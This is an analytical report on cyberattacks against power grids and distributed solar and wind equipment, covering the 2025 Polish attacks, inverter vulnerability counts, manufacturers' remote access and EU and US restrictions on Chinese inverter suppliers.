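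It is more plausible that the attack could have cut off heat to half a million customers than electricity. The large CHP plant heats about that many, and CERT Polska's published findings include nothing that would have cut off electricity to so many. Even the danger to heating is uncertain. The wiper was designed to destroy data on the plant's internal network, and losing those computers might have forced the plant to shut down, or staff might have kept it running without them.

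Investigators also disagreed about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers used largely overlapped with those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. Dragos, which worked on one of the affected sites, attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts. ESET also pointed to Sandworm with moderate confidence, based on the wiper, according to the Polish article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*. CERT Polska saw some similarities between this wiper and earlier Sandworm tools but thought them too general to support an attribution. It did not rule out that Sandworm was involved in some way.

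On 13 July 2026, Britain and the European Union's member states blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, for sabotage in Poland. The EU's statement, *Cyber / Russia*, says the targets included combined heat and power (CHP) plants. The FBI had already connected Static Tundra to Centre 16, so the governments' conclusion agrees with CERT Polska's but not with those of Dragos and ESET. The governments have not published their evidence.

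The answer affects how useful it is to compare Poland with Ukraine. If Sandworm attacked both, it blacked out parts of Ukraine through central control systems but failed to interrupt supply in Poland when it attacked scattered sites, and the difference in targets might explain why. If it was the FSB, the different outcome could reflect a less experienced team, since CERT Polska says this was the first destructive attack publicly attributed to Static Tundra. FSB responsibility would also mean that at least two Russian agencies have sabotaged power equipment, because military intelligence was behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

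### A small British generator

In July 2026, a small electricity generator in Britain reportedly stopped for four days after a cyberattack. The Telegraph first reported the attack on 22 August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. SecurityWeek noted that later reports by the BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times relied largely on the Telegraph's account, so they add little evidence.

The government has confirmed much less. According to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026), Energy Minister Michael Shanks said that a cyber incident had affected a small-scale generator, that there was no threat to the wider grid and that nobody lost power. He called the generator "tiny" compared with what most people would think of as a power station. The government has not publicly blamed Iran, and the four-day duration also comes from the newspapers.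 The generator's name, location and technology remain secret, as does how the attackers got in.

If the Telegraph is right, this is the longest known loss of generation in any of these cases, and it had no effect on customers because the grid replaced the small amount of missing power. Lovins and Lovins would predict this result for a small unit that fails alone.

Such a unit might not fail alone. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reports that a coordinated attack hit more than 30 American water utilities at around the same time. She also quotes Dan Bird, of the security company Horizon3.ai, warning that the next attack could hit several small operators at once. His company sells security testing, but events in Poland had already shown that this could happen. After the incident, the UK government briefed energy company chiefs on how to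 protect their equipment, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

### Whether attackers used AI

Investigators have not reported any use of AI at an energy site in these cases. The two early Ukrainian blackouts and the sPower incident happened before language models could write useful malware, and nobody has reported AI in the attacks of 2022. The method used in the British case is not public, so the use of AI can be neither confirmed nor ruled out.

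The only reported sign of AI is from the attack on the manufacturing company, which the attackers in Poland struck on the same day as the farms. They used a different wiper there, and CERT Polska thinks a large language model probably wrote most of it. This was a modest use of AI, since wipers are fairly simple programs that skilled attackers wrote for years without it. But the generated code had no distinctive features, so investigators could not use it to identify its author.

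CERT Polska found that the attackers had at least partly automated the destruction at the farms and had automatically reset communication devices at the smaller CHP plant. It doesn't attribute this to AI, and ordinary scripts could have done it. The automation seems to have been rigid. When it failed on one device at a farm, it did not continue to the next devices in that part of the network.

People apparently did the rest. At the smaller CHP plant, CERT Polska thinks the attackers tried passwords by hand. They failed to connect to some of the motor controls, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. They needed 11 days to prepare the attack on the plant, while at the farms they mostly repeated the same few steps. If AI can adapt to unfamiliar equipment, it would save attackers the most labor on work like that at the plant.

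### Comparing the cases

The table lists the cases in which attackers caused a blackout or reached generating sites, their control systems or their communications.

| Case | What attackers reached | Effect on supply | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Control systems of three distribution companies | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to about six hours; crews closed breakers by hand |
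| Ukraine, December 2016 | One transmission substation | About 200 MW of demand lost power | A little over an hour; staff switched to manual control |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | A substation control system | An outage of unknown size | Not public |
| sPower, United States, March 2019 | Firewalls for about 500 MW of wind and solar | None | Repeated gaps of under five minutes; a software update fixed the flaw |
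| Viasat, February 2022 | Satellite modems, including those for 11 GW of wind turbines | None | About eight weeks to reconnect more than 95 percent of turbines |
| Poland, December 2025: farms | Substation controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms | None | Time to restore contact not public; some equipment was beyond repair |
| Poland, December 2025: large CHP plant | The plant's internal network | None | No outage; security software blocked the wiper |
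| Poland, December 2025: smaller CHP plant | Controls for a steam turbine and water treatment | Plant stopped briefly; customers kept heat and power | Staff began recovery after about half an hour and reloaded backups |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small generator | Generator reportedly stopped; nobody lost power | Reportedly four days |

Customers lost power only in Ukraine, where attackers controlled parts of the network itself. No attacker in these cases stopped a large power plant. The only large generating site in the table is the Polish CHP plant, and its defenses withstood the attack. The table therefore mostly compares network controls with small generators, but decentralizing replaces large plants and leaves most network controls in place.

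The list is also short, and it probably omits more attacks on small sites than on large ones, which makes small sites look safer than they are. A blackout affecting 225,000 customers is impossible to hide, but a small generator can stop for days without anyone outside noticing. The public learned about the British incident from a newspaper a month later. It learned about the smaller Polish plant after seven months, and only because CERT Polska followed up a report in which the plant had blamed a contractor's error. Owners of other small sites may have mistaken attacks for equipment faults. CERT Polska recommends that companies report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, but The Record notes that the EU's main cybersecurity law requires much less reporting than that.

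The attackers differed too. Russian military hackers had months to prepare for the 2015 blackout and were attacking a country where Russia was already fighting. The person who disrupted sPower may have been trying out a known flaw on whatever devices were available. The difference between a blackout and a few minutes of lost contact therefore can't be attributed to the kind of site alone.

Finally, the results depend on whether success means cutting off customers or achieving what the attackers wanted. By the first standard, every attack on wind and solar in the table failed. But the Viasat attackers were targeting Ukrainian communications, which they disrupted, and they probably affected the German turbines by accident. If CERT Polska is right that the attackers at the Polish farms meant to destroy equipment, they largely succeeded.

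## Known weaknesses in solar inverters and how many can be reached

In Poland, attackers got in through devices exposed to the internet, some of which had known, unfixed flaws. Solar equipment often has the same weaknesses. Researchers have documented more than 120 flaws in it, and tens of thousands of solar systems are directly reachable from the internet. But those systems are a small fraction of the millions in use, and the equipment in large plants has flaws too. The clearest difference between small sites and large plants is that small sites often have nobody responsible for installing updates and changing passwords.

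### Disclosures and severity scores

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use a product in ways its owner didn't allow, such as reading private data or changing settings. A vulnerability disclosure is a public notice describing such a flaw. Researchers usually tell the manufacturer first and publish once it has released a fix or had a reasonable time to do so. Most disclosed flaws receive an identification number and a severity score from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more is considered high, and 9 or more is considered critical.

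The score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether an attacker needs a password or physical access, and on how much control over the product the attacker gains. It doesn't depend on how many people own the product, how many have installed the fix, or how much electricity an attack could disrupt. A flaw in a device that displays one household's solar output can therefore score as high as a flaw in a power plant's controller.

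Researchers normally demonstrate a flaw on their own equipment or accounts, so a disclosure doesn't mean that an attack has happened. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to find a site that uses the product and hasn't installed the fix, and then get past any other protection there.

The date a flaw is announced can also be a poor guide to when it was fixed. In August 2025 CERT@VDE, a German service that coordinates disclosures for industrial equipment, announced an inverter flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in January 2021. Owners who kept their software up to date had been safe from it for more than four years. Sometimes the announcement comes before the fix. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory about one manufacturer's inverters when the company had fixes for several products but was still preparing others.

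### The flaws on record

Forescout (2025) examined six of the world's ten largest inverter manufacturers. In March 2025, it announced 46 new flaws in products from three of them and reported nothing new at the other three. Some of the flaws, which have all since been fixed, would have let attackers change inverter settings or take over inverters completely.

Forescout also cataloged 93 earlier flaws, dating back to 2012, in products from 34 companies. It rated 80 percent of them high or critical. About 30 percent scored 9.8 or more, which generally means an attacker can take full control of the affected system.

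Forescout counted 38 percent of the earlier flaws in monitoring devices, 25 percent in cloud servers, and only 15 percent in inverters themselves. An attacker who takes full control of a monitoring device may only be able to read a site's output, or may gain a way to send commands to the inverter, depending on the product.

DER Security Corp (DERSec), an American company, keeps a separate public history of solar flaws and attacks. Solar Builder's *Nearly 50% of global solar power exposed to cyber exploitation* reports that the first edition, in November 2024, listed 79 flaws and that a 2025 update added 50. DERSec called the rate of disclosure "alarming."

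The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together or used to confirm each other. Forescout built its catalog partly from DERSec's. Forescout's 46 new flaws were published shortly before DERSec's update and probably make up most of the 50 that DERSec added. If so, the sudden rise mostly reflects one team's decision to look closely at a few manufacturers. In the three years before the rise, researchers had disclosed about ten solar flaws a year.

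DERSec also estimated that about 45 percent of the world's solar capacity, more than 1,000 GW, was exposed to "cyber exploitation." The total is so large that it seems to include all capacity that relies on products in which researchers have found flaws, whether or not the manufacturers have fixed them. It is better evidence of how many solar owners rely on the same few suppliers than of how much capacity attackers could take over today. DERSec sells software that detects intrusions into solar equipment, so it benefits when the danger looks large.

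DERSec found 50 disclosures of solar flaws but only four publicly reported attacks on solar systems, according to the *DER Security Report*, a notice from ERRA, an association of energy regulators. Owners may have missed or hidden other attacks. Jay Johnson, DERSec's technology chief, has warned against spreading fear. According to his early 2026 interview with pv magazine, no one had yet used a cloud service to take over solar devices in bulk.

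### Hijacked monitors in Japan

The best example of attackers taking over many small solar devices comes from Japan, where in 2024 hackers hijacked about 800 monitoring devices made by the electronics company Contec. The hackers used the devices to steal from bank accounts, according to PV Tech's *Addressing the growing cybersecurity concerns within solar*. A hijacked device is useful to thieves because their activity appears to come from its owner's internet connection. There were no reports of any effect on electricity supply.

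The Contec devices can't receive updates remotely, but owners can disconnect or replace them by sending someone to each site, so PV Tech goes too far in calling the flaw unfixable. Some owners may have already disconnected or replaced theirs. Raymaker and colleagues scanned the internet twice, four months apart, and the number of Contec devices they could identify worldwide fell from 686 to 512.

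PV Tech reports that, the same year, a Russian group gained access to the Lithuanian utility Ignitis through its solar monitoring software, obtained data from 22 sites, including hospitals and military academies, and demanded a ransom. The reported damage was to data and user accounts.

Neither group seems to have been trying to disrupt the grid, and much of the known exploitation of solar flaws is similarly opportunistic. Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* presentation says that botnets (networks of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker) have regularly exploited six of the 93 earlier flaws since 2022. Botnet operators generally want computing power and internet connections, which a solar monitor provides about as well as a security camera.

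The Contec case shows that one flaw can let attackers take over hundreds of separately owned devices, which is the common-mode failure that the Lovinses warned about. It is weaker evidence that attackers could turn off hundreds of solar systems, because these devices were installed to monitor the panels.

### How many systems strangers can reach

Raymaker and colleagues made the most detailed public count of solar systems that anyone can contact over the internet. They found 66,379 hosts in more than 150 countries. A host is a device or server at one internet address, such as a single inverter, a gateway that connects several inverters, or a website that an installer uses to manage many customers' systems.

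About 95 percent of the hosts had a web page for managing equipment, and 3 percent were portals that covered many devices or sites. About 5 percent accepted a communication protocol that typically allows direct control of an inverter. The researchers only observed what was publicly visible and did not log in or try to change anything, so they can't say how many of the management pages were protected by a strong password.

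A comparison of the software versions that hosts display with public records linked 11,826 hosts, or 18 percent, to known flaws. A match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The manufacturer may have repaired it without changing the version number, or the owner may have switched off the faulty feature. The method can also miss flaws, because many hosts don't display a version.

The total of 66,379 is probably too low. The researchers tested their sorting method by checking 100 hosts it had accepted as solar systems and 100 it had rejected. They found one mistake among the accepted hosts and two among the rejected ones. The method rejected about 1.7 million hosts, so if 2 percent of those were solar systems, it missed roughly 35,000. A sample of 100 is too small for a reliable estimate, but the number missed could be large.

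About 64 percent of the 41,755 hosts in the first scan were still reachable at the same address four months later. The true share may be higher, since a device that changed its address would have counted as gone. The researchers expanded their search from 34 brands to 96 for the second scan, so its larger total doesn't show that exposure was growing.

### A small share of the installed base

The study found 12,332 hosts in the United States, about one for every 500 of the country's more than 6 million solar installations. The comparison is rough, because one host can serve many sites and some internet addresses are far from the equipment they represent. Canada had 16,050 hosts, though it has far less solar power than the United States. China, which has installed more solar than any other country, had only 1,777. The counts seem to depend more on how installers connect equipment than on how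 much of it there is.

pv Europe reports that nearly 70 percent of small solar systems are connected to the internet, but most inverters can't be reached directly from it. A connected inverter usually contacts its manufacturer's cloud itself, so it doesn't need to accept incoming connections. A typical home router allows the outgoing connection and blocks strangers who try to connect from outside. An inverter becomes directly reachable if someone changes the router's settings or gives the inverter a public address, often to make maintenance easier.

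Warnings about the size of the solar fleet sometimes blur the difference between the devices attackers could contact one by one and those they might affect through manufacturers' systems. CSO Online quotes DERSec's chief executive, Thomas Tansy, as saying that more than 5 million US solar systems expand the attack surface "exponentially." That would fairly describe what attackers might affect through manufacturers, but it greatly overstates how many devices they could contact individually.

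The reachable systems also appear to control little capacity. Raymaker and colleagues added up capacity only for the Hawaiian island of Oahu, for use in a grid model. There, 571 exposed systems could produce 41.1 MW, an average of 72 kW each. That is well above the size of a household system, so many were probably on commercial buildings. If all the US hosts averaged the same, they would total about 890 MW, or 0.4 percent of the country's solar capacity. Oahu may not be typical, and a single management portal could control much more than 72 kW.

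Attackers may also be able to reach inverters that are not directly exposed to the internet, through the manufacturer's cloud service. In October 2026, the manufacturer Sungrow fixed a flaw in its cloud service that the security company Jakkura had found, according to *Sungrow patches iSolarCloud vulnerability after security researchers gain access* (2026). Guyot (2026) reports in *Sans mot de passe ni alerte* that the flaw may have exposed 470,000 European installations to remote commands, about seven times the number of hosts in the worldwide count.

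### Why the counts differ

Counts of reachable systems vary widely. A presentation from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) cites an earlier count by the security company Cyble of more than 134,000 solar products. According to the presentation, these may not all be vulnerable or misconfigured, though some allow access without a password. Cyble counted twice as many products as Raymaker and colleagues did later, but the two teams used different methods and definitions, so the lower total doesn't show that owners secured half of the products in the meantime.

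A newer European study by the security company Modat and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre used a much narrower definition, including only devices that the researchers could definitely connect to commercial plants. They counted 8,547 reachable systems at wind farms and solar parks (Zorz, 2026, *Thousands of wind and solar park systems sit exposed on the internet*), of which 7,942 were solar (Casey, 2026, *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*). Because of this restriction, they describe the result as a lower bound.

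The number of reachable systems depends heavily on the definition used. Nieuws.nl's *Kwetsbaarheid wind- en zonneparken Nederland bloot* (2026) puts the Dutch part of Modat's count at just over 140 systems, while Raymaker and colleagues found 1,949 solar hosts in the Netherlands. Some of the 140 belong to commercial sites, so they may matter more than a typical rooftop system. Many of the 140 showed only a login screen, but some offered full control.

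Modat's *To See the Wind and the Sun* describes Europe's scattered wind and solar sites as among the hardest targets to attack physically, but often easy to find and access online. This is a serious problem for the Lovinses' argument, because distance doesn't protect the sites from someone who connects over the internet. To damage 30 wind farms by hand, a saboteur would have to travel to each one.

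### Installers, passwords and updates

Raymaker and colleagues could not identify a brand for 53.7 percent of the hosts they found. They inspected 50 of these and found that nearly all had very generic pages, often with direct access to settings. They think many are systems that installers or other contractors set up, or products that one company makes and another sells under its own name.

If they are right, better products would solve only part of the problem, because an installer can make an inverter reachable from the internet even if the manufacturer shipped it unreachable. Installers may do this because checking a fault remotely is cheaper than driving to the site. The missing brands don't prove who was responsible in each case, though, and some of the exposed pages may come from a manufacturer's default settings.

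CSO Online quotes a solar specialist who blames years of price competition for weak security, including simple default passwords across whole product categories, which installers then leave unchanged. Changing a password takes a few minutes, but a homeowner whose panels work has no reason to ask whether the installer did it.

Manufacturers can still reduce exposure when they try. The researchers linked 451 reachable hosts to Enphase, a large American manufacturer, in the first scan and 394 in the second, and the company confirmed that it had been working to reduce the number. Without that confirmation, the 13 percent fall would prove little. Contec's count fell by 25 percent and another manufacturer's by 60 percent, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

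How quickly owners get a fix depends mostly on where the flaw is. When a manufacturer repairs its own cloud servers, every customer is protected at once without having to do anything. A flaw in an inverter or monitor remains until that device receives new software. Some manufacturers can update their whole fleet overnight, but an attacker who took over the update system could send malicious software to the same devices. Contec's devices in Japan had no remote updates.

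In the United States, voluntary guidance for small sites includes *Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters* (McCarthy, Marron and colleagues, 2024), the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidelines for home and small-business solar systems.

### How large plants compare

There is no public count of reachable control systems at large power plants. The nearest comparison is from Raymaker and colleagues, who report finding at least twice as many solar hosts as an earlier study had found programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. Factories and waterworks also use these controllers, so we can't tell from the earlier count how many are at large power plants.

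Fewer generators at large plants could be reachable even if their operators were no more careful, because there are far fewer large plants than solar installations. The US power sector has 23,476 utility-scale generators. If one in 500 were reachable, the same rate as for solar installations, that would be about 47 generators, each of which would probably matter much more to the grid than a rooftop system.

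Flaws are common in the equipment that larger sites use. In an April webinar for pv magazine (2026), Forescout reported that mobile routers often have several flaws and go without updates, and that botnets can quickly exploit flaws in substation firewalls once they are public. It also said attackers had repeatedly targeted the converters that connect older substation equipment to modern networks. CISA's advisories cover solar inverters as well as controllers for factories, substations and large power plants.

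Researchers also find it easier to study small equipment. Anyone can buy a home inverter and take it apart, but few people can experiment on the control system of a working gas plant, and plant owners rarely publish the results of their own security tests. The public list of solar flaws therefore can't show that inverters are less secure than the controllers in large plants.

Large plants don't always install fixes faster, either. Their operators often have to test an update and wait for a planned shutdown, because a faulty update could stop the plant. A home inverter updated from the cloud may receive a fix sooner. *Recommendations for Solar Energy Cybersecurity*, a presentation by authors from NERC, Sandia National Laboratories and SEIA, lists weaknesses at solar operators, including cloud systems that aren't regularly checked and updated, and shared accounts that administrators can't close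 when an employee leaves. It doesn't estimate how many operators have these problems.

The strongest evidence of a difference between large and small sites concerns staffing. PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* notes that large plants employ people to watch their networks, while at small sites this work increasingly falls to members of the public and business managers who may have no security training. The Polish attack fits this pattern, since the large CHP plant blocked the wiper that damaged computers at some of the farms.

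Danish experts describe a similar divide. Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) covers a report by SektorCERT, the Danish energy sector's cybersecurity center, on the Polish attack. The technology chief of the trade association Green Power Denmark told reporters that large Danish plants are well prepared, while security at smaller ones depends more on individual owners. Danish security rules apply only to companies and other entities that handle more than 25 MW.

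The farms that attackers hit in Poland were commercial sites, although Evertiq presents private solar installations as particularly exposed. If the farms averaged about 40 MW, many would have been large enough for the Danish rules to cover.

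## Vendors and aggregators that control many devices at once

Someone who breaks into a single rooftop inverter gains control of a few kilowatts. The inverter's manufacturer can often send commands to every connected inverter it has sold, which for the largest companies in Europe means tens of gigawatts.

### Why companies keep remote access

Manufacturers want remote access so they can fix security flaws, add features and diagnose faults without sending a technician, and some limit the warranty on inverters that stay offline. Partly because of those warranty terms, DNV estimates in its study for SolarPower Europe that more than 90 percent of home and small commercial systems in Europe are connected, though it uses a cautious 70 percent in its calculations.

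Installers keep access for maintenance, and aggregators earn money only when the devices respond to their commands. Companies that sell home energy apps often get full access too. Most of them reach the inverter through an interface that the manufacturer runs, so the manufacturer decides how much each can do.

At large solar farms, according to DNV, the manufacturer generally loses direct access once the farm is commissioned, and the farm's operator checks the commands going in and out. The manufacturer still supplies software updates. Remote access therefore recentralizes control mostly among small systems, which have the most scattered hardware on the grid.

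### How scattered devices fail together

Small systems that depend on one manufacturer's cloud can all fail from the same cause, even without an attacker. A faulty update sent to every inverter overnight could shut down a whole fleet.

Buying different brands helps only if the brands don't share something else, such as a cloud service. Solarman, a third-party cloud service for managing solar systems, has access to roughly 200 GW worldwide, according to DNV. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws that would have let an attacker take over any account on it. Credentials can also be a shared weakness. In 2023, solar owners in Romania used installers' login details to switch off a function that limits output when grid voltage is too high. They did this to sell more power, but it removed one of the utilities' means of controlling voltage.

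A break-in at a supplier doesn't always spread to the devices. When attackers got into the office systems of the wind turbine manufacturer Nordex in March 2022, the company cut its connections to wind farms and the turbines kept running. The same thing happened after an attack on Deutsche Windtechnik, which services turbines. In both cases the supplier noticed the attack before anyone had misused its remote access, but a supplier would have much less time to respond if the attacker sent commands first.

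### How much capacity one manufacturer can reach

DNV rated the disruption of less than 3 GW of capacity as insignificant, because Europe's grid is required to hold about that much in reserve. It estimated that losing more than 10 GW would most likely set off cascading outages, in which one failure triggers others, but said a more precise figure would require further research. It rated sudden losses as worse than gradual ones, which give operators time to respond.

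DNV then simulated disruptions on models supplied by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. It concluded that the grid copes well with sudden losses of generation, citing a 2023 event in which two French nuclear units disconnected, removing 2.66 GW of generation. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, well above the level at which relays cut off customers. DNV was more concerned about voltage. If many inverters abruptly changed their reactive power, voltage might swing fast enough to make other generators disconnect. DNV could not say how well existing equipment would counteract this, and the detailed results are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't check them.

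To estimate each manufacturer's reach, DNV added up inverter shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023, about 350 GW in all, and assumed that 70 percent of each company's inverters were connected. On that basis, seven manufacturers could each reach more than 10 GW, and 13 could each reach more than 5 GW. The table applies the same assumption to the seven largest.

| Manufacturer | Headquarters | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 | Reachable if 70 percent are connected |
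|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 GW | 80 GW |
| Sungrow | China | 54 GW | 38 GW |
| SMA | Germany | 30 GW | 21 GW |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 GW | 18 GW |
| GoodWe | China | 17 GW | 12 GW |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 GW | 12 GW |
| Growatt | China | 13 GW | 9 GW |

Only six companies pass 10 GW on these figures. DNV's count of seven may reflect how it grouped related companies.

The method probably overstates direct control. DNV chose the 70 percent figure for homes and small businesses but applied it to all inverters, including those at large solar farms. Rooftops hold about 65 percent of Europe's solar capacity. If every company's sales matched that average and manufacturers could reach only rooftop systems, Huawei's share would fall to about 52 GW and only four companies would pass 10 GW. Other errors make the estimate too low, because more than 70 percent of small systems are probably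 connected and sales have continued since 2023. The figures also measure capacity, and solar panels produce that much only in full sun. Even so, the largest manufacturers are so far above 3 GW that none of these corrections would bring them below it on a sunny day.

The six largest Chinese manufacturers supplied 63 percent of the shipments in DNV's data, and Chinese companies' share has since grown. By 2025, Chinese suppliers accounted for more than 80 percent of shipments to Europe, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis published by Energy Global. These companies compete with one another and run separate clouds, so a hacker who broke into one would not control the others. Their combined share matters mainly if the Chinese government could direct all of them.

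### The disabled Deye inverters

In November 2024, some American owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found that the devices had stopped working. heise online's *Photovoltaics* reports that the inverters displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. Inverters not connected to the internet kept working, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*.

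The cause seems to have been a dispute over sales territory. Sol-Ark, an American company, sells inverters that contain Deye's hardware and software. According to the Rossmann Group wiki, a consumer site, Deye had an exclusive agreement with a US distributor and disabled devices it believed others had imported unofficially. The wiki is a weak source, but EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters, also noted that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions, and it offered affected owners discounted replacements.

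Deye denied this. It told heise online that only "a few inverters" had shown a pop-up message, that all of them were in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled the devices in any way. BornCity reported that the shutdown also affected inverters in Britain and Pakistan. The number of affected inverters isn't public.

If offline inverters really were spared, the shutdown depended on a connection, but it could have been either a command from an employee or an automatic software check of the inverter's location. Either would mean that a manufacturer can disable equipment in another country over a commercial matter, without the owner's consent. The case is much weaker evidence about blackouts, because nobody reported any effect on the grid and many of the owners seem to have been running their homes off-grid.

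### Undocumented communication devices

In May 2025, Reuters reported in *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* that US experts had found communication equipment not listed in product documents inside some Chinese-made inverters. The report cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said that similar devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities often use firewalls to stop inverters from contacting China directly, but a hidden radio could bypass them.

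The report did not name the manufacturers, so none of them responded. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to disclose everything their products can do, and that an undisclosed function is not necessarily malicious. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of the idea of national security.

pv magazine India's *Hidden devices found in Chinese made inverters in the US reports Reuters* (2025) states that the magazine could not verify the Reuters story. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for named sources. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that there was still no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

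DNV's experience suggests an innocent explanation for at least some of the devices. Its testers have looked for deliberate backdoors in solar inverters and found no direct evidence of any. They did find that manufacturers commonly add cellular links to industrial equipment for reliability and support, and often document them poorly. An undocumented radio is a security problem whatever its purpose, because an attacker could use it too. But most Chinese inverters already have a documented connection to their manufacturer, so a hidden radio adds little to what the manufacturer can do to a typical home inverter. It matters more at large sites whose operators have closed that connection.

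### The dispute over Chinese suppliers

The case for treating Chinese suppliers differently rests on the risk of deliberate misuse rather than hacking. DNV scored each risk from 1 to 5 for impact, ease and likelihood, and multiplied the scores. Hackers gaining a manufacturer's remote access scored 36, and misuse with the manufacturer's cooperation scored 25. Such misuse would be very easy and very damaging, but it has no precedent and the victims might treat it as an act of war. DNV rated both risks high. It expected existing EU laws to reduce the hacking risk to medium but not to reduce the misuse risk, since a company under orders from its government can ignore a security standard.

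The Czech cybersecurity agency gave similar reasons for its formal warning, according to PV Tech's *Czech Republic warns of cybersecurity threat from Chinese solar inverters*. It argued that Chinese law lets the authorities intervene significantly in private companies, and it cited earlier Chinese hacking campaigns against the Czech Republic. None of this shows that Beijing has asked an inverter manufacturer to do anything.

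A Lithuanian law prohibits remote control of systems above 100 kW by manufacturers from countries that Lithuania considers high-risk. Most home systems are below that threshold. Owners can still buy Chinese inverters, but an approved third party has to handle remote maintenance and updates. The law has covered new systems since May 2025 and existing ones since May 2026. The IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) notes that some older sites need new equipment to comply.

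As the European Union's first step, the European Commission told EU-funded projects in April 2026 to exclude inverters from high-risk suppliers. An EU official named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as the countries of concern and said the Commission had relied partly on classified evidence (Pacheco, *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Projects already under way could avoid the exclusion if their backers submitted them for decision before 1 November (pv magazine, *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*, 2026). Investors and the renewable industry asked for more time, but the Commission refused (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026), and the deadline has now passed.

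A wider law is still under negotiation. The Commission's January 2026 draft of a new Cybersecurity Act would have let it designate whole countries as security concerns and then treat manufacturers linked to them as high-risk, according to the law firm CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*. In October, an expert group advising the Commission recommended restrictions in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026)). Member states have reportedly dropped the power to designate countries, although Chinese suppliers such as Huawei could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine parmi les pays* (2026)). As of early December 2026, the EU has a funding restriction but no general ban.

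Oddly, the funding restriction would exempt most rooftop systems, which depend far more on the manufacturer's cloud than utility-scale projects do. The IEA expects it to apply directly only to utility-scale projects, which professionals run under strict security procedures and where manufacturers usually have little direct access. Latvia and Estonia are exceptions, since 70 percent of household installations there receive some EU support, according to Abnett, Twidale and Chestney in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*.

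The United States has gone further. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), the communications regulator, added all foreign-produced inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, which keeps new models off the US market. In August it narrowed the entry to grid-connected inverters that have, or can accept, remote communication parts. It also exempted products that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). The list covers inverters from allied countries as well as from China, so concern about China alone is unlikely to explain it.

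Chinese officials and companies reject these measures. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU told Euronews that its members' products had long been reliable and asked the EU not to discriminate. Sungrow told Reuters that it strictly follows EU rules.

Uri Sadot, who runs a solar security company, raises a different objection in *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026). He accepts that a ban might make Europe more independent but doubts that it would make the grid much safer. He estimates that Europe already has more than 300 GW of Chinese-made inverters, which would keep running for years. Reuters and DW put the figure at 200 to 220 GW, but his argument holds at that level too. Many Western inverters also contain Chinese modems and processors. In the 2025 attack in Poland and a 2023 attack on Danish energy companies, the intruders got in through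 networking equipment from other suppliers, so the inverters' origin made no difference.

The shipment data support part of this. Under DNV's 70 percent assumption, SMA, SolarEdge and Fronius can each reach more than 10 GW, and a hacker who took over any of them could do as much harm as one who took over a Chinese company of the same size. If a ban moved Huawei's customers to SMA, it would reduce the risk of misuse by a foreign government but make SMA a bigger target for other attackers. But Sadot's examples are all break-ins, so they can't show that deliberate misuse is unimportant. Whether Europe should pay to remove that risk depends on the likelihood of a serious conflict with China, which technical evidence can't settle.

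The cost of switching suppliers is easier to estimate. The IEA found that buying inverters from companies outside the high-risk countries adds just under 2 percent to the cost of a utility-scale project. For homes, it adds 3 to 4 percent with common string inverters and around 20 percent with hybrid models that also manage a battery. Forecasts of the effect on construction vary much more. The head of the Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, expects installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next few years. Wood Mackenzie forecasts a reduction of at least 5 percent in Central and Eastern Europe through 2030.

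### Limiting what any one company can do

Other remedies limit remote control whoever holds it. Each has a cost, and each leaves a gap.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local control: the inverter follows stored settings and ignores outside commands | Owners give up aggregator payments and remote repairs | Known flaws remain until someone visits |
| A regulated gateway: commands that change output pass only through a grid operator or another supervised company | New equipment at each site, and staff to run the system | The gateway's operator becomes a shared controller |
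| Limits on remote commands: some companies can read data but not change settings or software | A second company has to do the maintenance | Attackers can break into that company too |
| Regional hosting: servers must be in the same region as the devices | Manufacturers may have to move or duplicate servers | Staff abroad may still log in or write the updates |
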